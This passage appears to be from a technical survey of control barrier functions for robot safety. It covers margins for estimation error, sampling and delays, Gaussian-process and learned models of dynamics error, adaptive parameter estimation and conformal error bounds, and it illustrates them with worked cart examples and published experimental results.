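On the real robot, which had a mass of 102 kg instead of the modelled 96 kg, an operator steered the right hand towards a box. With ε = 30, the hand stayed clear of the box in all four approaches. With ε = 50, the barrier function became negative in all three approaches, and the spheres that represent the hand and the box overlapped by up to 8 cm. The box's sphere is larger than the box, so an overlap does not necessarily mean contact.

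Lee and colleagues tuned ε by trial and error, as Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest, and did not measure the disturbance, so the size of the guaranteed set is unknown. Their baselines had no safety margin. A comparison with an ordinary barrier that used slightly larger collision shapes would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the form of the extra term.

### When the robot does not know where it is

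An error in the estimated state affects every quantity in the filter: h, L_f h and L_g h. Let η bound the distance between the true state and the estimate. Suppose also that L_f h + α(h) changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance between states, and L_g h by at most L₂. The barrier condition holds at the true state if, at the estimate,

L_f h + L_g h u + α(h) ≥ η(L₁ + L₂‖u‖).

This is a measurement-robust control barrier function. The margin includes a term for the size of the command because a strong push is risky when the safe direction is uncertain. For the cart that direction never changes, so L₂ = 0. One can also bound the distance and speed errors separately, by b = 15 cm and e = 0.1 m/s. With rates of 2 per second, the filter then subtracts 1 m/s² from the permitted acceleration, and the cart stops 25 cm short even if its sensors are perfect.

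Such a margin may not exist around obstacles. Rober, Jia and How (2026) note in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that a valid ordinary barrier does not guarantee a valid measurement-robust one, especially as the estimation error grows. Other filters search for a single command that would be safe at every state the robot might be in. If an obstacle ahead could lie slightly to either side of the robot's path, steering left is safe for some of these states and unsafe for others, so the robot slows down or stops.

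Rober and colleagues compromise by taking the worst case of L_f h + α(h) over all possible states, but evaluating L_g h only at the estimate. The true L_g h may differ, so meeting the filter's condition does not by itself guarantee safety. After each solution, they therefore bound the effect of that difference. If the chosen command satisfies the filter's condition by at least this bound, the barrier condition also holds at the true state.

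The worst-case calculation is slow and conservative, so a second version uses a neural network to supply the margin. The network first learns to imitate the worst-case filter. It then trains on simulated trajectories, with penalties for leaving the safe set, for changing the policy's command and for using a large margin. The learned version loses the guarantee because the network can predict a margin that is too small.

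The comparison used a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle 25 cm in radius while staying within altitude and tilt limits. The table gives results for an error level of 0.3, which in a simpler planar test meant errors of up to 30 cm in each position coordinate and 15 cm/s in each velocity. The quadrotor flew from 1,000 starting states with each filter.

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Computing time per step |
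|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Large fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Margin adjusted during flight | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| One command safe for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case drift | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

At an error level of 0.1, even the ordinary barrier failed in only 0.1 percent of flights. Small estimation errors made little difference in this task, so an engineer who tested only with a good estimator could miss the problem.

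### Ten runs with a drifting robot dog

Rober and colleagues tested the learned filter on a Unitree Go2 robot, which had to walk past two obstacles to a goal. A motion-capture system gave the robot its exact position relative to the obstacles at the start. It then relied on its own odometry, which adds up its estimated movements. In earlier runs, the odometry had underestimated the distance walked by up to 18 percent, or 54 cm after three metres. The experimenters also shifted the estimated position 15 cm to the right.

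The robot made ten runs with each filter, from starting positions spread along a line. It collided in three runs with the ordinary barrier, once with the first obstacle and twice with the second, and in none with the learned margin. A run counted as a collision if the robot's centre entered an obstacle's keep-out zone, which includes room for the body.

The three collisions had two causes. On the left of the course, the sideways shift put the robot's estimated position on the wrong side of the first obstacle, and the filter corrected too little. On the right, the shift would have steered the robot clear of the second obstacle, but by then the robot had walked much farther than the odometry indicated.

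Ten runs per filter are too few to establish a difference in collision rates. If the two filters were equally safe and three of the twenty runs failed at random, all three failures would occur with the ordinary barrier about one time in ten. The match between the collisions and the known errors is stronger evidence than the count. However, the learned filter used an error bound that its designers had set to cover both the injected shift and the growing drift. The ordinary barrier had no such information, and no run tested it with obstacles enlarged by the same bound. A robot in ordinary use would need to get that bound some other way, and odometry drift has no fixed upper limit unless the robot can correct its position periodically.

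### Commands held between samples

The barrier theorem assumes that the controller updates the command continuously as the state changes. A computer keeps each command constant until the next sample, so the barrier condition may be satisfied when the computer checks it but violated before the next sample.

The acceleration-commanded cart starts at rest two metres from the line, with rates of 2 per second and a policy that always requests more acceleration than the filter permits. If the computer samples every half second, the filter first allows 8 m/s² and holds that command until the next sample, by which time the cart has moved one metre and reached 4 m/s. The cart then brakes at 12 m/s², hard enough that it ends up backing away, and the next command sends it forwards again. It crosses the line at 1.9 m/s during the fourth interval, 1.6 seconds after the start. If the computer samples every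 100 milliseconds, the cart never crosses the line.

The result depends on the product of the rate and the sampling interval, so rates of 100 per second would cause the same trouble with samples every 10 milliseconds. High rates suppress model errors, but the sampling interval also limits how high they can be.

To rule out such failures in general, a designer can require the condition to hold with room to spare at each sample. Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derives a margin for safety conditions that involve matrices. For a single function h and α(h) = γh, it is

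Δt · (L_F + L_G b_u + γL_h) · (b_F + b_G b_u).

The last bracket bounds how fast the state can move, where b_F, b_G and b_u are the largest sizes of the drift, the input directions and the command. Multiplying it by the sampling interval Δt bounds how far the state can travel between samples. The middle bracket bounds how much the barrier condition can change per unit of distance, and contains the steepest slopes of L_f h, L_g h and h. The margin is proportional to Δt, so it shrinks as the sampling interval gets shorter.

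With a top speed of 3 m/s and samples every 10 milliseconds, the speed-commanded cart loses 3 cm of usable space in front of the line, the farthest it can travel between samples. The acceleration-commanded cart, with rates of 2 per second and accelerations of up to 5 m/s², loses about 13 cm. Neither of these simple carts needs a margin at this sampling rate, but the formula adds one because it must also cover robots for which no one can do the exact calculation.

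The high-order version applies the same reasoning to ψ_(r−1). One term in Usevitch's formula uses the slope of the original function, but the derivation requires the slope of ψ_(r−1), which is what the 13 cm figure uses. The theory also covers teams in which some robots deliberately choose the commands most harmful to safety, if the others can compensate. Usevitch does not test it in simulation or on hardware.

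Delays between measurement and action add to the error in a similar way. If the filter acts on a state that is 50 milliseconds old, a cart moving at up to 2 m/s with accelerations of up to 5 m/s² may be as much as 10 cm closer to the line and 0.25 m/s faster than the filter assumes. With rates of 2 per second, the error formulas give an overshoot of up to 35 cm.

Several of these errors usually occur together. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) therefore builds a high-order barrier that handles both bounded disturbances and measurement errors, with commands that stay constant between samples. For the cart, the total margin is the sum of the separate margins.

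Higher rates make an exponential filter less sensitive to model errors but more sensitive to sensor errors, and a high relative degree makes this tradeoff harder. A disturbance in the r-th derivative of h causes an overshoot proportional to 1/(p₁p₂⋯p_r), where the p's are the filter's rates, while an error in the measured h shifts the required r-th derivative by p₁p₂⋯p_r times the error. With all rates at 5 per second, that product is 5 for relative degree 1 and 625 for relative degree 4.

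The filter also needs the derivatives of h up to order r − 1, and each differentiation amplifies noise. If a sensor measures distance to within 1 millimetre every 10 milliseconds, speeds computed from successive readings can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, and accelerations by 40 m/s². Most engineers instead smooth the signal, which adds delay, or compute the higher derivatives from the nominal model, which reintroduces the model's errors.

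## What does a guarantee from a Gaussian process model promise?

A robust margin needs a bound on the model error, which so far the engineer has had to supply. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from measurements and also estimates how large its error may be at each state. A filter can then keep a small margin where the robot has plenty of data and a large one where it has little.

### A prediction with an error bar

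Suppose the floor in front of the wall is uneven, so that the cart has an unmodelled acceleration w that depends on its distance d from the wall. Before any measurement, the Gaussian process treats w at each distance as a normally distributed random variable, here with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². It also assumes that nearby values are similar. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two places. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

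k(d, d′) = s² exp(−(d − d′)²/(2ℓ²)).

Here s is the initial standard deviation, and the length scale ℓ sets how far the influence of a measurement reaches. After one measurement y at distance d₁, with sensor noise of standard deviation σₙ, the prediction at any other distance has

mean = y k(d, d₁)/(s² + σₙ²), variance = s² − k(d, d₁)²/(s² + σₙ²).

With more measurements, the formulas use matrices instead of fractions, but the principle is the same. The table shows the predictions after one reading of 0.8 m/s², taken three metres from the wall, with s = 1 m/s², ℓ = 1 m and σₙ = 0.1 m/s².

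| Distance from the wall | Predicted w | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.79 m/s² | 0.10 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0.48 m/s² | 0.80 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.11 m/s² | 0.99 m/s² |

The variance formula does not contain y, so a reading of 8 m/s² would leave the standard deviations unchanged, even though it would suggest that the engineer had chosen the wrong s.

### A margin that grows with the command

Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, treat both f and g as unknown. They learn the two together, because a measurement of ẋ only ever reveals the sum f + gu. At relative degree 1, the expression L_f h + L_g h u + α(h) is linear in f and g, so for a given state and command it is normally distributed, with some mean m(u) and standard deviation σ(u). The filter requires it to be nonnegative with a chosen probability p. This is a chance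 constraint, and it is equivalent to

m(u) ≥ c σ(u),

where c is 0 for p = 50 percent and 2.33 for p = 99 percent. The mean is linear in the command and the variance is quadratic, so if g is uncertain, a larger command can need a larger margin. The quadratic program becomes a second-order cone program, which is still convex and which standard solvers handle well.

For the speed-commanded cart, suppose the unknown drift has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and the cart moves at the commanded speed times a gain of 1 ± 0.2. With γ = 1 per second and p = 99 percent, the condition is

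u + 2.33 √(0.1² + 0.2²u²) ≤ d.

Two metres from the wall, the cart's speed limit is now 1.34 m/s instead of 2 m/s. If only the drift were uncertain, the limit would be 1.77 m/s.

Dhiman and colleagues simulated a car-like vehicle that had to pass two round obstacles. Their barrier combines distance and heading, so speed and steering both appear in its first derivative. In one test the vehicle's wheelbase was twelve times as long as the initial model assumed. With p = 50 percent, which ignores the uncertainty, the vehicle hit an obstacle. With p = 99 percent it slowed down and turned away. These were single runs, so they illustrate the margin's effect but do not test whether 99 percent is the right number.

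### Products and slopes of uncertain functions

At relative degree 2 the filter needs ḧ, which is the rate of change of L_f h:

ḧ = ∇(L_f h)·(f + gu).

If f is uncertain, so are L_f h and its gradient. The formula multiplies that gradient by f + gu, which is also uncertain, and the product of two normally distributed variables is not normally distributed.

Wheel slip on the acceleration-commanded cart is a simple case. Suppose the slip q depends on the speed, so that ḋ = −v + q(v), while v̇ = u + w. Then

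ḧ = (q′(v) − 1)(u + w).

The slope q′ now affects how well the brakes work. Under a squared-exponential kernel, the initial standard deviation of the slope is s/ℓ. If the slip's standard deviation s and the length scale ℓ are both 0.1 m/s, the slope's standard deviation is 1. The model then gives a 16 percent chance that braking speeds up the approach to the wall.

Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics*, avoid the unknown distribution by using only its mean and variance. For two normally distributed numbers X and Y with means x and y, variances V_X and V_Y and covariance C, the product has

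mean = xy + C, variance = x²V_Y + y²V_X + 2xyC + V_XV_Y + C².

The barrier condition adds k₁h + k₂L_f h to ḧ. Because L_f h is correlated with the product in ḧ, the condition's variance also includes their covariance. Khojasteh and colleagues prove that the condition's mean is linear in u and its variance is quadratic in u at every relative degree. Above degree 2, they suggest estimating both by random sampling.

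The 2020 paper prints the last two terms of the variance of the product XY as 2C². For independent X and Y, these terms equal zero instead of V_XV_Y. Because C² cannot exceed V_XV_Y, the printed formula can understate the variance but not overstate it, and an engineer who copies it may end up with too small a margin.

Khojasteh and colleagues turn the mean and variance into a probability using Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. The multiplier c then becomes √(p/(1 − p)).

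| Required probability | Multiplier for a normal distribution | Multiplier from Cantelli's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 9.9 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 31.6 |

If the cart's acceleration is uncertain by 0.2 m/s², both rates are 2 per second, and the requirement is 99 percent, the cart stops 12 cm short of the line with the first multiplier and 50 cm short with the second.

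The larger multiplier is unnecessary on many robots. If the cart's wheels do not slip, ḋ = −v is exact and only v̇ is uncertain. Then L_f h is known, ḧ is normally distributed, and the smaller multiplier applies. Khojasteh and colleagues need the larger one because they also learn the relation between position and velocity.

The test was a simulated pendulum that had to avoid angles between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. It started at 75 degrees, almost at rest, and the filter had no information about f or g except the relative degree. The proposed torques were all random at first, between −20 and 20, and the random share fell from 100 percent to 1 percent over 100 steps of 0.01 seconds each. The filter rejected torques that pushed towards the forbidden range, and the pendulum came down to the edge of that range and stayed there. Meanwhile the model learned the dynamics accurately.

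### Learning one number instead of the whole robot

A robot with 12 state variables and four commands has 60 unknown functions in f and g. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (Aali and Liu, 2024) presents a method that learns only what the filter needs, which is the difference between the true and modelled values of the barrier condition. Fernando Castañeda and colleagues had done this at relative degree 1. Aali and Liu extend it to high-order barriers and prove that this difference separates from the modelled part only if the class K functions are linear, so in practice the method covers exponential barriers.

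The training data come from measured values of h. At relative degree 2, the method differences these values twice and subtracts the model's prediction, so the data are subject to the noise amplification described earlier. The kernel makes the predicted error linear in the command, so the filter is again a second-order cone program.

In the cruise-control simulation, the true car weighed 3,300 kg, but the nominal model put its mass at 825 kg and the speed of the car ahead at 16 m/s instead of 14. The filter had to keep a distance of at least 30 metres. It failed with the nominal model, but the learned filter, using 119 data points, kept the distance and behaved much like a filter that knew the true dynamics. In a second simulation, an active suspension had to limit the vertical movement of a car's body to 6 cm. The true masses and spring stiffnesses were 2.25 times the nominal ones. The nominal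 filter exceeded the limit, but the learned filter, using 174 data points, stayed within it.

### Data cannot establish the relative degree

Aali and Liu assume that a barrier valid for the nominal model is also valid for the true robot. The true robot must therefore have the same relative degree as the model at every state, and they leave removing this assumption to future work. Khojasteh and colleagues also take the relative degree as known. They argue that engineers usually know what kind of machine they have and are unsure only of things like its mass and drag.

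Measurements could not replace that knowledge. Relative degree 2 requires L_g h to be exactly zero throughout a region, and a finite number of noisy measurements can show only that it is small. It also requires the command's coefficient in ḧ to be nonzero at every state, including states between the measurements. For the cart between two walls with h = 1 − x², data from the right half alone would show only negative coefficients and could not prove that the coefficient reaches zero at the centre.

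In the model of Khojasteh and colleagues, the second-order condition assumes that L_g h is zero, which conflicts with the learned distribution. Every entry of g is uncertain, so L_g h has positive variance at each state and is exactly zero with probability zero. Mechanics justifies the assumption for a real cart, and an engineer can build it into the model by fixing the relevant entries of g at zero.

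### When no command passes

The margin can be so large that the filter has no solution, even if the motors have no output limits. Suppose the acceleration-commanded cart obeys v̇ = a + bu, and the engineer's initial estimates are 0 ± 1 m/s² for the drift a and 1 ± 0.5 for the gain b. The policy has only ever commanded u = 1 m/s², and the cart has always accelerated at exactly 1 m/s². These data determine the sum a + b, but they reduce the uncertainty in b only from 0.5 to 0.45.

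For any other command, the acceleration is now uncertain by 0.45 times the distance from u = 1. Braking with u = −4 should give −4 m/s², but the 99 percent upper limit is +1.2 m/s², and braking harder raises it. The lowest acceleration that the filter can certify is therefore 1 m/s² towards the wall, at the one command the cart has tried. Once the barrier condition requires a lower acceleration, no command passes the filter's check.

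A short tap on the brakes solves the problem by providing a measurement at u = −0.5. With noise of 0.1 m/s², this one measurement reduces the uncertainty in b to about 0.07, and the filter can then certify braking at 2 m/s² with a command of −2.5. Lowering the required probability to 95 percent also helps, but less. Without the extra measurement, the filter would still need a command of −10.4 to certify the same braking.

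With several commands, the same reasoning applies to each direction in the space of commands. If the expected effect on the barrier in some direction exceeds the multiplier times its standard deviation, a large enough command in that direction satisfies the safety condition. Castañeda and colleagues studied this question at relative degree 1, and Aali and Liu derive conditions for high-order barriers. Aali and Liu's sufficient condition requires the expected effect to exceed this threshold in every direction, although their proof needs only one such direction. Meeting the requirement in every direction is impossible for a robot with two or more commands, because some combination of commands always has no expected effect on the barrier.

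Dhiman and colleagues suggest that if no command passes their safety test, the robot could ask a human to take over or provide more data. They add that a safe command may still exist, because the test is conservative.

### A model that updates every millisecond

A Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulate, because the number of steps needed to compute it from scratch grows with the cube of the number of data points. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, keep the number of data points fixed. In their simulations the model always holds 100 points, half chosen for accuracy near the current state and half for accuracy elsewhere. A new measurement arrives every millisecond and replaces an old one that adds little. Each update reuses the previous result, so the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of points,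 and the controller runs at 1,000 cycles per second.

The method requires a known g. Like the robust filter of Tan and colleagues, it can handle a slope under the cart but not wheel slip.

Gutierrez and Hoagg compared three versions of a controller in each of two simulations. In one, a pendulum with unknown friction, drag and spring forces had to stay within 45 degrees of upright while following a path that came within 1 percent of that limit. In the other, a wheeled robot on a 30-degree slope drove past four obstacles to a series of goals. All three versions kept every constraint in both simulations, but only the one that used the learned model in both the filter and the controller beneath it did the whole task well. When the filter kept its initial error bound instead of updating it, the pendulum could not follow the path near the limits, and the robot's filter intervened constantly. The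 bound thus provided the safety, while learning allowed the systems to use more of the safe space and perform more accurately than they could have with a worst-case margin.

That initial bound was very loose. It allowed for an unknown acceleration of about 1,000 rad/s², about 15 times the largest acceleration gravity can cause in this pendulum.

### One step or the whole trajectory

A filter that runs 100 times a second applies its 99 percent test 1,000 times in ten seconds. The chance of passing every test would be 0.004 percent if failures were independent, and 99 percent if one constant error dominated the whole trip. The first figure is far too low because the floor does not change between steps, so a margin that covers the slope now will probably cover it a hundredth of a second later. The actual chance lies between the two figures and depends on how much unfamiliar ground the robot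 crosses.

Passing the second-order test with a given probability at every instant does not guarantee that the whole trajectory stays in the safe set with that same probability, although Dhiman and colleagues state that it does. Suppose a robot drives along a wall while its policy keeps pushing it sideways, and the floor consists of 100 stretches with independent tilts. If each tilt has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the margin, the margin suffices along the entire wall with a probability of only 37 percent. A failed test need not put the robot over the boundary, since a short stretch may end before the robot gets there, but the 99 percent probability for each stretch is not guaranteed for the whole trip.

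One remedy is to require a higher probability of success at each step. To keep the total chance of failure over 1,000 steps below 1 percent, however the failures are correlated, each step must succeed with a probability of 99.999 percent. The multiplier on the standard deviation is then 4.3 for a normal distribution and 316 with Cantelli's inequality.

*Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani, 2020) uses a bound that covers all states in a bounded region at once. With a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables, every component of the true f lies within β standard deviations of its prediction throughout the region. If so, a barrier that tolerates any error within this bound keeps the robot safe on every trajectory for all time, so the probability does not fall as the number of steps grows.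 With ε = 1 percent, the lower bound on the probability is about 98 percent for the cart's two state variables and 89 percent for a quadrotor's twelve.

Jagtap and colleagues accept several limitations to get this guarantee. They assume that g is known. Their margin uses the largest standard deviation anywhere in the region, so one unexplored area makes the filter conservative everywhere. They also use the older, stricter barrier condition, under which the robot may never move closer to the boundary. The computer search for a suitable barrier may never finish.

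### The size of the multiplier

The formula for β is

β = √(2‖f‖² + 300 κ log³((N + 1)/ε)),

where N is the number of data points, κ measures how much information they can carry about f, and ‖f‖ is a norm that measures how rough f is from the kernel's point of view. Aali and Liu use the same formula. With their 119 data points, ε = 5 percent and κ = 1, β is already about 376. A standard deviation of 0.01 m/s² would then require a margin of 3.8 m/s², which is most of what the cart's brakes can deliver. An engineer who uses a multiplier of two or three instead gets a practical filter, but this theorem no longer supports its stated probability.

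Gutierrez and Hoagg use a different bound that involves no probability. It holds at every state if the norm stays below a known number and the measurement noise never exceeds a known limit ρ in magnitude. They also describe the noise as normally distributed with standard deviation ρ, but such noise exceeds ρ in magnitude about a third of the time, so the guarantee requires the assumption of bounded noise.

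### What the measurements cannot check

Both kinds of bound depend on the norm of an unknown function. A bump 5 cm wide in an otherwise smooth floor has an enormous norm under a kernel with a length scale of one metre. If every measurement misses the bump, the data look like those from a smooth floor, and the predicted uncertainty is small on both sides of it. A sudden change from carpet to tile is outside the squared-exponential kernel's function class, however large a norm is assumed.

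This assumption can fail even in a simulation. With the kernel and norm limit that Gutierrez and Hoagg chose for the pendulum, no permitted function can exceed 1,000 rad/s², but the spring force in their simulation grows without limit as the cube of the angle. The pendulum never gets near the angles where this would matter, and the measured errors stayed within the bound. Still, the assumption can fail unnoticed even when the designers wrote the equations themselves, so it is hard to confirm for a real gearbox.

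The chance constraints of Khojasteh and Dhiman do not require a norm limit, but they depend on a comparable assumption about the kernel. Their 99 percent is a degree of belief, and it corresponds to a 1 percent failure rate only if real robots vary in the way the chosen kernel describes.

### Data that the filter selects

A filtered robot gathers data only in the states and with the commands that the filter allows. If the prior is correct, the update remains valid even when earlier measurements influenced where later ones were taken. But gaps in the data can persist, because the margin is large where data are scarce, and the filter then keeps the robot from going there to collect more.

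In a second test by Dhiman and colleagues, the initial model of a car-like vehicle overestimated the wheelbase by a factor of eight and was very uncertain. Without learning, the vehicle got stuck between the two obstacles because no command passed the 99 percent test there. When the model was updated every 40 steps, the vehicle drove through the gap. The model assumed that the vehicle's behavior depends only on its heading, not its position, so measurements from open ground also applied between the obstacles. If there had been an icy patch in the gap, the same assumption would have made the model confident in wrong predictions there.

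Aali and Liu filled the gaps more directly. In the first episode of their cruise-control simulation, the car ran with the nominal filter until it broke the distance limit, and they trained the model on data from that run. They then repeated the simulation with the learned filter, adding data each time, until a run finished without a violation. The probability they state applies to the trained filter and does not cover the violations that occurred during training.

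## What happens when the model error is learned during operation?

A Gaussian process gives an error estimate with each prediction, but its guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the unknown function. Neural networks and simple parameter estimators handle large amounts of data more easily and can keep learning while the robot moves, but their predictions come without an error estimate. If a filter simply adds the prediction to its nominal model, the remaining error can still carry the robot out of the safe set. Designers therefore have to decide what to learn and how to bound the remaining error.

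### The whole residual or only its effect on h

A designer can learn the residual dynamics themselves, which means estimating the error in the rate of change of every state variable. The result then serves any number of safety functions. But a filter for one safety function needs only their effect on the barrier condition, which is what Aali and Liu's method learns. At relative degree 1, the residual changes ḣ by

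b(x) + a(x)·u,

where b collects the errors in the drift and a, with one entry per command, collects the errors in the input directions. For a robot with four commands, that is only five functions. They apply only to the h they were learned for, so a new safety function requires new training.

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, train neural networks to predict a and b. They record h during a run, differentiate it numerically, subtract the rate the nominal model predicts, and fit the networks to the difference. The quadratic program then uses the corrected ḣ. Like Aali and Liu, they assume the true robot has the same relative degree as the model.

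A corrected filter takes the robot to states that the old filter avoided, where the networks may be wrong. Taylor and colleagues therefore alternate between collecting data and retraining. They also average the commands of the nominal and learned filters, giving the learned one more weight with each episode. This prevents abrupt changes in behaviour but weakens the correction. If the learned filter requires braking of 4 m/s² and the nominal one 2 m/s², equal weights give 3 m/s², which is too little to satisfy the learned condition.

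Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot. In simulation, the robot's mass and motor parameters differed from the model by up to 15 percent, and the filter had to limit how far and how fast the robot tipped. With the nominal filter, h fell below zero twice. After ten episodes of learning, h stayed positive. On a physical Segway with a limit on the tipping rate, data from three episodes were enough to prevent the violation that the nominal filter had allowed. They show only one run per controller in each setting and do not prove a bound on the networks' errors.

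A follow-up, *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020), derives a lower bound on h from the error that remains in ḣ after learning. On the Segway, h stayed above this bound both with and without learning. However, the bound uses the error computed from the completed run, so it does not predict how low h could fall in the next one.

### Slopes of a learned function

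At relative degree r, the filter needs the r-th derivative of h. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) show that the model's error in this derivative again splits into a part that depends only on the state and a part that multiplies the command. They train a network to estimate both parts. Producing the training data requires differentiating h numerically r times. They acknowledge that errors in this step can degrade the network, and leave that problem to future work.

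The tests used a simulated wheeled robot that drives at constant speed and can only steer. In each test, the wheel radius, the distance between the wheels or the driving speed differed from the model's value by 30 percent. From 50 starting points chosen to make failure likely, the nominal filter allowed 36 unsafe trajectories around a fixed obstacle and 32 around a moving one. The learned filter allowed none, although zero failures in 50 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

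Learning the whole residual avoids differentiating the measurements, but the filter may have to differentiate the learned function. With the wheel slip q(v) described earlier, for instance, the filter needs the slope q′ to compute how strongly braking affects the approach to the wall. A high-order barrier can require up to r − 1 derivatives of the learned residual.

Software can differentiate a neural network exactly, but the network's slopes can be wrong even where its values are nearly right. Suppose the error in the predicted slip varies with speed as a sine wave, with an amplitude of 1 cm/s and a period of 10 cm/s. The slope is then wrong by up to 0.63. If the true slope q′ is zero, the filter may misjudge the effect of the brakes by up to 63 percent.

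This difficulty disappears when the residual first appears in the same derivative of the barrier function as the command. For example, a slope under the cart only adds an acceleration w to the command, so the second-order condition contains w but not its derivative.

### Estimating a few constants

An adaptive barrier restricts what it has to learn. The designer assumes that the robot obeys

ẋ = f(x) + Y(x)θ + g(x)u,

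where the functions in Y are known and the parameters in θ are unknown constants. For a cart on a uniform slope, θ is the extra acceleration, and Y adds it to v̇.

Cohen and Belta (2022), in *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, extend this approach to high relative degree. They integrate the equation of motion over short intervals, so the data are differences between measured states and nobody has to differentiate a noisy signal. Each stored interval gives a linear equation for θ. The estimator continuously adjusts its estimate to reduce the mismatch in all the stored equations, and the estimation error never exceeds

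ν(t) = ν₀ exp(−Γ∫λ dt).

Here ν₀ is the largest error possible within a known range of parameters, and Γ is a gain the designer chooses. The number λ measures how well the stored data determine the least certain combination of parameters. The filter uses the estimated model and subtracts a margin of ‖L_Yψ_(r−1)‖ν(t).

Suppose the cart's extra acceleration lies between −1 and 1 m/s², so ν₀ = 2 m/s². Ten stored intervals of 0.1 seconds give λ = 0.1, and with Γ = 20 the bound shrinks as e^(−2t). The margin falls from 2 m/s² to 0.27 m/s² after one second and 0.04 m/s² after two. With both filter rates at 2 per second, the margin keeps the cart an extra 50 cm from the wall at first, 7 cm after one second and 1 cm after two.

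The margin shrinks only if the data separate the effects of the unknown parameters. If the cart also has unknown friction proportional to its speed, data collected at constant speed show only the combined effect of slope and friction. Then λ = 0, and the margin stays at its initial size until the cart changes speed.

Cohen and Belta prove, without relying on probability, that the safe set is forward invariant from the start, even while the estimate is still poor. The proof requires constant parameters in the assumed range, correct functions in Y, exact data, and a barrier that remains valid with the margin. The uncertainty also must not appear in a lower-order derivative of h than the command does. This condition allows the slope but excludes wheel slip.

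### When the known functions are wrong

The formula for ν(t) does not include the mismatch between the fitted model and the data, so the margin shrinks even if Y is wrong. Suppose the floor is level until the last metre before a painted line, then slopes down enough to accelerate the cart by 1 m/s². On the level part, the estimate settles at zero and the margin nearly vanishes. When the cart reaches the slope, the filter does not account for almost all of that acceleration. Until the estimate catches up, the cart can pass the line by almost 25 cm, about as far as with no learning.

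*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in simulation. A flying robot controlled by acceleration commands had to follow a circle of radius two metres that lay inside a forbidden sphere of radius three metres, so the filter had to keep the robot out continuously. An unknown force pulled the robot towards the centre and grew with distance. An adaptive barrier with suitable functions in Y and a carefully tuned gain kept the robot outside the sphere. With constant functions instead, the robot spent 92 percent of the time inside, although only about 3 mm deep.

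When the force alternated between attraction and repulsion, even the tuned barrier with suitable functions failed, because θ was no longer constant. The robot was inside the sphere 42.5 percent of the time and went about 7 cm deep. With several obstacles and a repulsive force, the estimate diverged and the robot's average distance from the obstacles was about five billion metres, so the run counts as free of violations.

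### Three loops at different speeds

Neural Barriers replace Yθ with a neural network that can represent many more kinds of error. The robot's model is the nominal one plus a learned residual d̂(x). A number D is meant to bound the error in every component of d̂, and the filter requires the high-order barrier condition to hold for every residual within that bound.

For the cart, the condition is

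u ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v − (learned correction) − (1 + p₁ + p₂)D.

With rates of 2 per second, the margin is 5D: one D for the possible error in the acceleration and four for the possible error in the speed. Because the same bound D covers every component, a cart whose wheels never slip must still leave room for slip. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a single bound can be too conservative in some directions and suggest separate bounds as an alternative.

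The method runs three processes in parallel:

- The filter solves its quadratic program 100 times a second, using the latest finished network.
- A training process produces a new network about twice a second from recent data.
- A calibration process updates D ten times a second by testing the current network on measurements that were not part of its training.

Training integrates the combined model from each measured state to predict the next one, then adjusts the network to reduce the prediction errors. This works with irregular sampling times and needs no numerical derivatives. The residual is a weighted sum of three small networks. Each training round adds a new network and drops the oldest, so the robot's behaviour does not change abruptly.

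Separating training from control matters because training is slow. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) used the same arrangement without the calibration process. A training round on ten seconds of data took 0.55 seconds, while one step of the filter took only 1.4 milliseconds. The paper's adaptive baseline reprocessed its stored data at every control step, which took 10 milliseconds with half a second of data and 51 milliseconds with ten seconds, too slow for 100 steps a second. The drawback of separating the two is that the filter always uses a network trained on slightly old data.

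### An error bound from recent mistakes

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. Suppose the model has made nine errors, and that these and the next error are exchangeable, so all orderings of the ten are equally likely. The next error then has a 10 percent chance of being the largest. The largest error so far therefore bounds the next one with a probability of at least 90 percent, which is called 90 percent coverage. Unlike the Gaussian process bounds, this bound requires no kernel and no limit on the roughness of the unknown function.

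A robot's errors are not exchangeable, because successive measurements resemble each other, the wind changes, and the robot moves into new places. Pan and colleagues use a weighted method from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), in which an error from k samples ago gets the weight ρ^k, with ρ between 0 and 1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that data distributed differently from the new case harm the coverage less if they are given less weight.

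Forgetting limits the confidence level the method can reach. The unknown next error has weight 1, and all the past errors together weigh at most ρ + ρ² + … = ρ/(1 − ρ), so their share of the total weight is at most ρ. With ρ = 0.8, the past errors have at most 80 percent of the weight, so no amount of data gives a finite bound with 90 percent coverage.

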